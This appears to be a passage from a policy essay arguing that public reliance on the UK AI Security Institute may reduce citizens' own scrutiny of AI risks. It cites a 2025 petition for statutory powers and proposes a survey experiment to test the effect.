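Funding AISI to monitor AI could make everyone else less careful. A person who would have read about a new model's risks may assume that AISI has dealt with them and that her own scrutiny would add little, so p falls. Schudson would call relying on AISI sensible if the specialists can do the job, but she is mistaken if she thinks AISI can keep a dangerous model off the market.

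But AISI can reassure only people who have heard of it, and there may not be many. In May 2025 someone started a petition to Parliament to give AISI legal authority to evaluate models before their release. At one point it had 15 signatures and was projected to reach about 84, according to Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025). A petition for an extra bank holiday had more than 3,000. The incidents of 2026 may have made AISI better known. Its warnings also reach people as free news, which lowers c and could make people more watchful.

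A survey experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could tell one group that a government institute tests new models, a second group that it tests them but can't stop a release, and a third group nothing. They could then ask everyone to sign a petition like the one from 2025. If the first group signed less often than the third, AISI's existence would be making people less watchful. If the second group signed more often than the first, part of the reason would be that people think AISI has powers it lacks.
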